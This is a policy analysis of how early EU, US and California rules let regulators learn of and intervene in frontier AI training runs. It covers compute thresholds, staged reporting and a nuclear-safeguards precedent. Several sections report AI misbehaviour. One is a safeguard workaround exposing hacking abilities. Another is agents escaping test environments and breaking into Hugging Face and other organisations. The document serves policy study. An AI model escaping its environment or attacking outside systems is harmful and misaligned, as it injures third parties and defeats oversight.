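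In the EU, the European Commission can follow up on the short Article 52 notice by using Article 91 to request documents and information from the model's provider. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. A developer could reply that a planned model has no provider yet, though this would sound odd from a company that had just notified the Commission about it.

Security is harder to require in advance. Under the Commission's guidelines, the duty to protect a model against theft begins when its training compute passes 10^25 operations, which happens on about day 6 of the illustrative run. A developer is unlikely to be able to protect 50,000 chips against theft of the model in six days, so it has to prepare earlier. But the Commission has no express power to inspect those preparations or to delay the run until they are finished.

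The American scheme of 2023 to 2025 only collected information. Neither the proposed rule nor the executive order behind it let officials demand better security, change the start date of a training run or block the run. A company that truthfully reported having almost no security would have met its reporting duty.

California's SB 53 doesn't let the state stop a run either. According to a Reuters explainer carried by CNA, the state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. That is about half a percent of the cost of renting chips for the illustrative run.

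### While the model is training

During the run, officials can test intermediate versions of the model, though these may understate what the final model can do. For instance, a version saved before reinforcement learning may handle long tasks poorly, and the model may improve a great deal in the last few weeks. Officials therefore have good reason to act on a worrying result on day 58, but should treat a clean one as only weak evidence that the final model will be safe.

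*Article 92* lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to do this before release.

It is less certain whether "before release" includes a model still in training. It would be strange if the Commission could impose duties from the threshold crossing but not check compliance. But a developer could argue that the Act's exclusion for research, development and prototyping covers every unfinished model. The Commission's case for access is stronger if the developer has already announced an EU release.

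The Commission's first requests for information don't settle the question. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August, five days earlier than Mondaq does. The requests about copyright and training data went to more than 30 companies. The safety requests also covered outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then evaluate the model under Article 92.

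A pause would have to come from the European Commission's *Article 93*, which lists three kinds of measure the Commission can request:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative;
- mitigation measures, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk;
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

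The market restriction does not apply to training, because a model on its developer's own cluster is not yet on any market. SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* gives the Act's definition of making a model available, which is supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity.

The remaining option is mitigation. The Commission might try to argue that this includes a pause in training, since nothing in the text rules one out. But it would first have to evaluate the model and show a serious concern, and it might also hold a structured dialogue with the developer. A training run on a cluster the size of Stargate Abilene could finish in the first week of this process.

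Otherwise, a pause depends on the developer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that company policies commonly describe conditions for halting development, such as dangerous capabilities appearing before safeguards are ready, and specify when to test models during training. The companies wrote these policies and can change them.

Outside testers also depend on the developer's consent. The federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works through voluntary agreements (Hatheway, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute is larger, but it has no legal power to make companies share models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). In November 2026 a House of Commons committee listed ten gaps in British AI law, including weak controls on training and internal use,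 and the lack of any power to halt deployment (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

### After training ends

Once the final weights exist, the regulator can try to keep them from being stolen, limit what the developer's staff do with them, or restrict their release.

The EU's clearest powers are over release. The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and it can fine a developer that ignores a requested measure. An industry executive quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He also thinks having to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a fine.

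For internal use, the Commission would again have to rely on mitigation measures, which require an evaluation first. The measures are easier to defend for a finished model than for one in training, because testers can cite results from the version that staff are using. No American law imposes a general delay on internal use. The voluntary federal review gives officials access to a model before release, but the June 2026 order that created the review gives them no right to refuse release.

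### The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June

Ten days after that order, the US government turned to export controls. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement applied worldwide and covered foreign nationals working for Anthropic in the United States. The law firm Mayer Brown writes in an analysis on Mondaq that another American company had reportedly warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards. The workaround gave users access to cyberattack abilities that the safeguards normally blocked, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

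Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports that the restrictions ended on 30 June and that access returned on 1 July. American and foreign customers lost access for nearly three weeks because of a problem with two models' safeguards.

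The legal basis was also questionable. The department relied on a power over technologies essential to national security and on rules about foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown calls it novel to treat a model as a controlled item and access to it as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security had said in three earlier opinions, still on its website, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

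On 26 June, the day of the second letter, another developer announced that it had shown its new models to the government before release and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners. This was less disruptive because customers had to wait but didn't lose a service they already relied on. With earlier notice of Mythos and Fable, officials could have asked Anthropic to build a way to separate groups of users before anyone depended on the models. They might still have missed the flaw in the safeguards, which became known only later.

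A similar letter sent during a training run could also bar foreign staff from working on the model, if their access counts as an export. Dean Ball, who helped to draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, estimates in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that foreign nationals make up as much as half of research staff at leading AI companies. Losing them might effectively stop a run, even without a law on training. This is speculation, and a court might well reject the export theory, but the 2023 scheme contained nothing comparable.

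### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face caused damage before any customer was involved. OpenAI was testing agents' hacking abilities when the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models powered the agents and that OpenAI called the event unprecedented. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into real organisations during similar tests, after a configuration error left supposedly isolated environments connected to the internet.

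OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, so no reporting duty could have warned officials of the attack itself.

Earlier reports could have helped by letting officials ask how the developer would isolate its tests and who would monitor the network traffic. A report due at release would come too late if the model caused harm during testing. The incidents also complicate the case for testing during training, because the tests themselves created the danger. A regulator that asks for more tests should also require properly isolated environments, or the tests may cause the accidents it wants to prevent.

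Neither the US nor the EU had a system that would reliably have alerted officials. The Reuters explainer found no broad US duty to disclose dangerous behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, about three weeks after the attack.

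### Can anyone forecast what a model will do?

Critics of early reports rightly point out that nobody can test a model that does not exist, so a report at the planning stage gives the size of the run and little else. An official who learns that a run will use 1.5 × 10^26 operations still does not know whether the model will help people design weapons or merely write better software. The official can treat every large run as dangerous, which is expensive, or file the notice and wait, in which case reporting early achieves little.

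The evidence on forecasting is mixed. Ball writes that Anthropic's Mythos was about on trend for its size and training compute, though its hacking abilities seemed a startling advance to the public, and that people had forecast such abilities for years. If he is right, officials who knew the compute in advance could have expected a model of roughly this strength. But Ball wrote this after Anthropic announced the model, and he gives no earlier forecast with a checkable number and date.

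Companies can make their forecasts more specific. Under METR's template for company safety policies, a developer would use scaling laws to estimate how much training compute its models would need to exceed set scores on capability tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that better measurements during training could help identify worrying models early, but describes this as ongoing work.

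OpenAI proposed a simpler yardstick in a statement published on the same day as Amodei's November essay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the yardstick would be perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is close to what scaling laws forecast best, so a developer could include a predicted figure in its planning report. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes comparisons difficult. Even with a common method, the regulator would have to guess what the predicted perplexity meant for the risk of cyberattacks.

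Even an uncertain forecast helps with scheduling. Suppose a developer expects a model to pass a dangerous level of hacking ability at 1.2 × 10^26 operations but could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The illustrative run might then reach that level as early as day 35, most likely around day 70, or not at all. A regulator could use this forecast to arrange a first test by day 35, though it would be a poor basis for banning the run.

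A model's behaviour is harder to forecast than its abilities. People had expected models to become good at hacking, but OpenAI did not expect its agents to attack an outside company during a test. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that regulating models case by case will fail because scientists and regulators don't know how to determine a model's future dangers reliably. This argument also weakens the case for completion reports, because better information about a finished model does not help much if nobody can interpret it.

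### What needs lead time anyway

Some preparations make sense whatever the model's capabilities. The weights of a very large model are worth stealing even if the model is harmless, and testers need to be in place before anyone knows the results. The size and dates of a run are the most useful facts a regulator can have for these preparations.

Anthropic's postponement of pre-training by at least six weeks gives an idea of the time involved. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that the company also wanted to improve the model's alignment. UA.News reports that sensitive models now train on isolated clusters and that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Dozens of engineers have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following them.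 Anthropic already took security seriously before the delay, which it may still extend.

Governments need time to find staff as well. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people just before its new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If each evaluation occupied six people for a month, the unit could run six evaluations at once, with nobody left for other work. Tens of models may soon exceed the EU threshold. Britain is better resourced, with more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, while the American body gets $10 million a year.

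The time needed for outside testing is harder to estimate. Testers tend to work towards the developer's release date, so they may have had less time in past tests than they needed. The federal review allows up to 30 days. The National reports that Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is partly meant to leave more time for safety testing. In June 2026, it took 18 days to get from the Commerce Department's letter to the end of the restrictions, even though the models were finished and the concern was specific.

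The illustrative run, which starts on 1 May and ends on 27 July, gives officials these amounts of time:

| Report | Days before training starts | Days before training ends |
|---|---|---|
| EU planning report, filed 15 March | 47 | 134 |
| US planning report as proposed, filed 15 April | 16 | 103 |
| Crossing report at 10^25, two-week delay | none | 68 |
| Crossing report at 10^26, sent at once | none | 29 |
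| Crossing report at 10^26, two-week delay | none | 15 |
| Completion report | none | none |

Security work should be finished before training starts, and work as long as Anthropic's would take at least 42 days. Only the EU planning report would arrive early enough, with five days to spare. The American report would arrive 16 days before the start, so the regulator would have to ask for a postponement, because it would have had no power to order one.

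For testing, the time left before training ends matters more. A report sent on crossing 10^25 leaves more than enough time for a 30-day test of an intermediate version of the model. A report sent immediately on crossing 10^26 leaves about a day too little, even if testing starts the same day.

A completion report can still leave time for proper testing if the developer waits before using or releasing the model. In the example, partners get the model 36 days after training ends, so a 30-day test would fit if the report arrived within six days. But the developer can shorten that gap, and no current American law lets officials extend it.

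### Two proposals for a power to block

Anthropic has put forward two different ideas about when the government should be able to intervene. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that the company had shown to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only if it was both foreseeable and imminent that the model would cause more than $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people killed or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control.

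Independent evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would periodically assess the company and its models. If they found an imminent risk, they would have to notify the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that no other federal agency could independently halt a model's development, deployment or internal use.

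Early reports would be of little use under this bill because a model that does not exist yet can hardly pose an imminent risk. Even a perfect forecast would not justify an order before training. An incident like the attack on Hugging Face could be evidence of future risk, but the department would still have to show that harm on the required scale was imminent.

Critics compared Anthropic's leaked draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026 that includes an emergency power to shut models down. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that they mainly objected that the draft made models much harder to block and set no standards or licensing for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

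Bullock also argued for limiting the shutdown power because a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse it, in a comment quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. The June letter makes this concern more than theoretical, since one department shut off two models worldwide without first going to court. Requiring the government to convince a judge is a reasonable safeguard against that. Congress could keep that requirement while lowering the high bar for harm.

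Anthropic defended the general approach. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the aim was to let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. He also said that some of Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to turn into legislation.

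Six weeks after the leak, Amodei proposed much stronger rules. Companies would have to assess safety, alignment and security risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block releases or deployments that posed unacceptable risks. His fifth principle would directly slow the development of the most powerful models. According to UA.News, he considered limiting the compute companies use to improve capabilities, but preferred to prohibit the training and deployment of models that reach a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards. An agency would set the levels.

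Under the preferred version, the agency can stop a run before it starts only if it predicts that the model will reach the prohibited level. Otherwise it has to wait until an intermediate version reaches that level, and by then the dangerous weights already exist and the developer may have spent most of its budget. A compute limit would be cruder, but the agency could apply it on the first day using only the planning report.

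Some critics think the proposal would still let development move too fast. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said that nothing in it would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Westover and Sheffield worry that companies would continue dangerous work, now with official approval. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

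The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports requiring the assessments but expects that a company could game them if it wanted to. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports concerns that tighter rules could restrict competition and give established companies more influence over industry standards.

Bullock liked much of the essay but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for its proposals, since the only federal bill the company had promoted was the October draft. He suggested that somebody write the strong bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it. Such a bill would need to require reports at the planning stage as well as give the agency blocking power. If the agency first heard of the illustrative run when it crossed 10^26 operations, the developer would already have spent two-thirds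 of the money.

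## Powerful models trained below the threshold

If training on the illustrative cluster stops at 9 × 10^25 operations, after about 53 days, a developer subject to a threshold of 10^26 owes no notice before, during or after the run. Officials would not hear about the run even if legislators made every deadline months earlier.

The runs that officials miss in this way may produce some of the most capable models. According to 财联社's *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026), a Chinese newswire report of 5 December, Anthropic says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

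The claim is vague. "Most" could mean five models out of eight, and without compute totals nobody can tell whether a given model used 2 × 10^25 operations or 9.9 × 10^25. The statement also came without a counting method, so it isn't clear whether the figure includes reinforcement learning.

No outsider has confirmed the claim either. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic in October, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. That assessment was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not about training compute, but a company this careful would probably also want to keep a list of compute totals private.

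At least one Claude model may be well above the threshold. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who guessed that training Mythos took around 10^27 operations. His estimate is weak because he based it on Anthropic's overall supply of compute. It doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement, which covers only most of the year's models.

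Anthropic had said something similar about an earlier model. Ethan Mollick, a business professor quoted in Willison (2025), said the company told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model, that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. At $1.80 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $30 million pays for about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, enough to require a notice in the EU but not in the United States. The available figures for other developers are mostly old and not much of a guide to the models of 2026. Meta's largest Llama 3 model used about 4 × 10^25 operations, and outside estimates put the original GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25.

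### Why less compute can be enough

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, while a threshold written into law stays where it is. Let C be the compute that a given ability requires today, T the threshold, and k the factor by which the requirement falls each year. The ability drops below the threshold after

log(C/T) ÷ log(k) years.

The illustrative run takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations. If the compute needed to match that model's capability falls by a factor of three each year, an equally capable model will need less than 10^26 operations in about four months and less than 10^25 in about two and a half years. If it falls tenfold each year, those times are about two months and 14 months. Both values of k are assumptions, and estimates of the true rate vary a lot.

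AI tools may be speeding this up. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that they now raise engineering output at OpenAI and Anthropic as much as if engineers worked 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times at the start of 2026. Some of the improvements also stay secret. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic on a research advance connected with Mythos that the company would explain only to outside reviewers. An official who knew exactly how much compute was used to train Mythos would still have underestimated the model.

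Reinforcement learning is another likely cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and with more reinforcement learning at the leading companies, though the timing doesn't prove that either caused it. Both the EU and California count reinforcement learning toward a model's total training operations. But if an operation spent on it adds more skill at coding or hacking than an operation spent on pre-training, two models with the same total can have very different abilities.

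Developers who follow the leaders can save compute in other ways. They can distill the leaders' models, copy efficiency gains that the leaders have already proven, and train on the same reinforcement-learning tasks. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. A thorough report on a leading model would therefore give officials a rough idea of what unreported models might be able to do half a year later.

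### California's November report

The California Legislature wrote in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in the future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

A year later Governor Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he was responding to public alarm over the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. The resulting report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", is dated 16 November. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts.

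The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), proposes independent safety testing and verification through all stages of training, development and deployment. This would be a large change, because under SB 53 the main report about a model is due only at deployment. Evaluators can't test a model in training unless they know that the run exists. The state would need a planning report, or at least a notice on the first day of training, but the announcement's recommendations include neither.

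That list doesn't mention the 10^26 threshold either, and accounts differ on who would be covered. The announcement refers to baseline standards for all AI companies, which, taken literally, would need no threshold and would cover even a two-person start-up. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* instead describes duties for major developers of advanced models, so "major" would have to be defined. If legislators reused SB 53's definition of a frontier model, the testing would not cover most of the Claude models of 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the choice of companies among the design questions that will shape how California manages these risks for years.

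The recommendations would also give regulators better evidence than the public gets now. The state would license evaluators and require them to send it their unredacted findings. It might assign evaluators to companies instead of letting companies hire them. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The recommendations are not binding without legislation, which lawmakers could introduce from 7 December.

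### 10^25 or 10^26

In Washington, the dispute is about lowering the threshold. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October classifies models trained above 10^25 operations as frontier models. Anthropic's statement about its own models is the best argument for that number. If most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26 operations, a federal law with that higher American threshold would miss most of a leading developer's models.

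David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to the bill in a post on 17 October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to Diario TI, Amodei also wants a law that applies only to frontier companies, so the two sides disagree more about how to identify those companies than about the aim.

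Sacks has a point about the trend. On the illustrative cluster, 10^25 operations already cost only about $13 million, and the price will keep falling, so a well-funded start-up could pass the threshold without coming close to the leading models. The burden on such a start-up depends on what the rules require once it passes the threshold. A one-page notice is a small burden for a company that has spent $13 million on chips. Regular outside evaluations are a much larger one, and a start-up might reasonably train a smaller model to avoid them.

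Legislators could require a short notice at 10^25 operations and reserve the expensive duties for larger companies or for models that do badly in tests. The lower threshold would also make reports arrive earlier. The run that stops at 9 × 10^25 operations passes 10^25 on day 6, and a notice sent that day would give officials 47 days before training ends. But the efficiency gains that are making 10^26 too high will eventually make 10^25 too high as well, so the law would have to let an agency adjust the threshold.

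### Triggers other than one run's compute

California's 2025 expert report on frontier AI policy recommended looking beyond compute to models' capabilities, risks and number of commercial users, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. To compare such triggers, suppose the run of 9 × 10^25 operations starts on 1 May and ends on 22 June.

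| Trigger | First report | Timing relative to the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | none | none |
| 10^25 operations, reported at the crossing | 6 May | 47 days before |
| Size of the company, with notice of every large run before it starts | 30 April | 53 days before |
| Quarterly report on the previous quarter's runs | 15 July | 23 days after |
| Fortnightly disclosure of how the company divides its compute | 15 May | 38 days before |
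| Measured ability | when a test shows it | during training at the earliest |
| Incident | after the incident | unpredictable |

**Revenue and spending.** A regulator can identify a large company from last year's accounts, before the company has planned its next run, so officials already know whom to ask for early reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that American bills often combine a compute threshold with a test of cost or revenue. SB 53 applies its revenue test on top of the compute threshold, so the test can only exempt companies. The California State Assembly added a revenue test, then set at $100 million, to spare smaller start-ups. To catch models below the compute threshold, legislators would have to make revenue an alternative to compute.

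A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, goes further. It lists 10^26 operations alongside a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending or in AI revenue, and more than 500 AI employees. It also has a separate requirement about what the company's systems can do. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the state's fiscal adviser, reviewed the text in January. Research spending is probably the best of these tests, since a laboratory can spend heavily for years before it sells anything. But a trailing company that cheaply distils a powerful model would fall below all of these thresholds.

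A company test also has to specify which runs to report, or the regulator will receive notices about every small experiment. A simple rule would require any developer that has trained even one model above 10^26 operations to report its later runs above, say, 10^25. If Greenblatt is right about Mythos, this rule would cover every sizeable later Claude model. It would not cover a developer that never crosses 10^26.

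Ability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about, but they require a model to test, so reports based on them would tend to come late in training. Pre-training loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, is a partial exception because the developer can forecast it before the run and measure it throughout. OpenAI has suggested it as a basis for limits. An efficient algorithm lowers the loss even when total compute stays small, so a loss threshold could trigger a report on a run that a compute threshold misses.

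In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI's loss curve by publishing Anthropic's own. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a model could stay on the safe side of a loss threshold and become dangerous afterwards.

Tests of the finished model include that stage, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Amodei also proposes no values for his ability thresholds, and until an agency sets some, developers can't know in advance which runs they would have to report. User numbers become available even later, because a model has no users until its developer deploys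 it.

An incident report always comes too late to prevent the incident it describes, though it may help prevent the next one. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). California's November report would shorten the 15 days to 48 hours and cover more kinds of incident. On 20 July, OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face. If SB 53 had covered the attack at all, a report would have been due on 4 August under the 15-day limit, or on 22 July under the 48-hour limit. SB 53's incident rule also applies only to frontier developers, so a company that has always stayed below 10^26 has no duty to report even a serious incident. To fill this gap,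 legislators would have to separate the incident rule from the compute threshold.

Quarterly reports are due on fixed calendar dates, so they don't need a trigger event, and they can cover a company's three largest runs whatever their size. They suit slow training, but a faster run, such as our 53-day example, can start and finish between two reporting dates. On a cluster as fast as Stargate Abilene, a developer could train dozens of such models in a quarter. Requiring companies to report planned runs as well would restore early notice, but also the disputes about what counts as a plan.

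*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they divide all their compute, so that outsiders can check whether a promised slowdown is real. A company would log each job with its chip-hours, its owner, and the code and data it uses. It would convert different chips to a common unit, and staff and AI classifiers would then separate work that improves capabilities from everything else. The company would publish the percentage of compute used for each, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify the figures. In the paper's example, capabilities work takes 66% of compute at a company that isn't slowing down and 20% at one that is.

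In September, Anthropic voluntarily published a snapshot of its compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. California's November report recommends requiring developers to disclose something narrower, the compute they use to automate AI development.

This kind of disclosure covers every run, whether it uses 10^24 operations or 10^27, so a developer can't avoid it by staying below a threshold. But percentages don't identify individual runs. If a company stops its experiments for two months and gives the same chips to one large run, the capabilities share stays at 66% and the public doesn't learn about the change. The log behind the percentages is more useful because it records individual jobs as they happen. A regulator with access to it could find a large run within days and would depend much less on the developer's notices.

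Companies could still cheat, and Dean and Larsen worry most about capabilities work that is done on outside compute or labelled as something else. They consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. For a fleet the size of Stargate Abilene, 6% is about 46,000 H100s, almost as many as in the illustrative cluster. At 40% utilisation, those chips could train a 10^26 FLOP model in about nine weeks.

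## Combining reports, with precedents from other fields

If a developer reports a run only once, officials have nothing from the same company to compare the report with. Several short reports on one run would let them check the figures in each report against those in the next. The American proposal of 2024 covered past and planned training in one quarterly notice, and the EU collects an early compute estimate and a fuller model report later, but neither requires the same few figures at every stage.

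### Four reports on one run

Suppose a law with a threshold of 10^26 operations required four reports. The deadlines here are examples, applied to the illustrative run from 1 May to 27 July.

1. **Planning notice.** At least 30 days before training starts, so by 1 April, the developer gives the expected total, the start and end dates, the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation and the compute behind any reused weights. This fits on one page.
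2. **Update.** If the developer decides to change the total by more than a fifth, or either date by more than a week, it sends the new figures within two days.
3. **Crossing confirmation.** Within a day of passing 10^26, around 27 June, the developer gives the date of the crossing and its current estimate of the end date.
4. **Final figure.** Within a week of the end of training, so by 3 August, the developer gives the actual total and dates and explains any large difference from the forecast.

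Officials can estimate the crossing date from the planning notice. A run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations over 88 days should pass 10^26 on about day 58. If the confirmation of the crossing arrives on day 45 instead, the cluster is running about 30% faster than forecast. Either training will end around day 68, or the model will reach about 1.95 × 10^26 operations by 27 July. Officials can ask which outcome to expect while the run is still under way.

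The crossing date also provides a check on the final figure. If the developer reports a crossing on day 58 and then a final total of only 1.2 × 10^26 on day 88, the cluster must have slowed to about 40% of its earlier speed. Reinforcement learning might explain some of the slowdown, and the developer should be able to explain the rest from its training logs. Most such differences will be innocent, but it would be more suspicious if a developer's final figures were always a third above its forecasts.

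When a developer drops a plan, it sends a closing notice and pays no penalty. Officials can delete the file if training had not begun. Otherwise, the developer should include in the notice the compute used and whether it is keeping the weights, because that compute counts towards any later model that starts from them. Officials also need a rule to ask the developer for an update if they have heard nothing by about day 73, when a run 20% slower than forecast would cross the threshold.

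### An early-warning line

A developer that plans to stop at 8 × 10^25 operations does not have to file a planning notice under this law. If it then extends the run a few days at a time to 1.1 × 10^26, officials may not learn of the run until it crosses the threshold, six days before training ends.

A second, lower reporting threshold would help. If it were set at 5 × 10^25, the developer would send a brief report on about day 29, a month before the cluster could reach 10^26 and 35 days before this run ended. For the full illustrative run, advance notice would double from 29 days to 58.

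The gain is smallest for a run that only just passes the threshold. By the notice-time formula, officials then get notice equal to the time the cluster takes to go from the line to the threshold, minus any reporting delay. That is 29 days on the illustrative cluster, less than three days on one with ten times the chips, and about 46 hours on one the size of Stargate Abilene.

Legislators could avoid this by setting the line in days. The notice would be due once the developer was within 30 days of the threshold at its current speed. On the illustrative cluster, that happens at about 4.9 × 10^25 operations. A cluster with 500,000 chips would reach the threshold within 30 days of starting, so its notice would be due before training began.

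A reporting line below the threshold would produce more reports on runs that never reach it. With a line at 5 × 10^25, these runs would cost between about $63 million and $126 million in chips, assuming 40% utilisation and $1.80 per chip-hour. There is no public count of these runs. If the number of runs above a given size halved each time the size doubled, which is only a guess, this line would produce twice as many reports as the threshold alone, and half would concern runs that never reached the threshold. A line at 10^25 would cover tens of models.

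Some of the extra reports would be useful in themselves, since Anthropic says that most of its 2026 models stayed below 10^26. With a reporting threshold of 5 × 10^25, officials would hear about a run of 9 × 10^25 operations 23 days before it ended.

### Nuclear facilities: from 180 days to the decision to build

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons. To plan its inspections and install its equipment, it needs to know the design of each facility. Under a rule from 1976, countries normally had to send the design of a new facility at least 180 days before nuclear material first arrived, when much of the building might already exist. After a decision by its board in 1992, the agency moved the first report to the decision to build. The IAEA describes the current sequence, known as modified Code 3.1, in its guidance for governments:

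- The country reports as soon as it decides to build the facility or to authorise construction, whichever comes first.
- It sends further information as the design develops.
- It completes a full questionnaire at least 180 days before construction starts.
- It sends a version based on the facility as built at least 180 days before nuclear material arrives.
- It reports any significant change once it has decided on it, and again after completing it.

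The early notice can contain very little detail. The agency's example is "two light water reactors, approximately 700 MW each". This suits training runs, since a developer could report "one model, about 1.5 × 10^26 operations, starting in May" long before it had settled the details. The reason for early notice also applies to training runs. The agency wants to discuss inspection equipment while a country can still change the drawings, which may save money later, and a developer can arrange access for outside testers more easily before it sets up the cluster.

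Nuclear rules also offer a way to define a material change. The UK government's draft 2026 regulations would require staged reports for an existing facility when a design change alters its purpose or type, its category of nuclear material, its design capacity or its maximum inventory. A similar list for training runs might name the expected total, the dates, the cluster and any plan to use the model inside the company. Developers would then have less room to argue about what "material" means.

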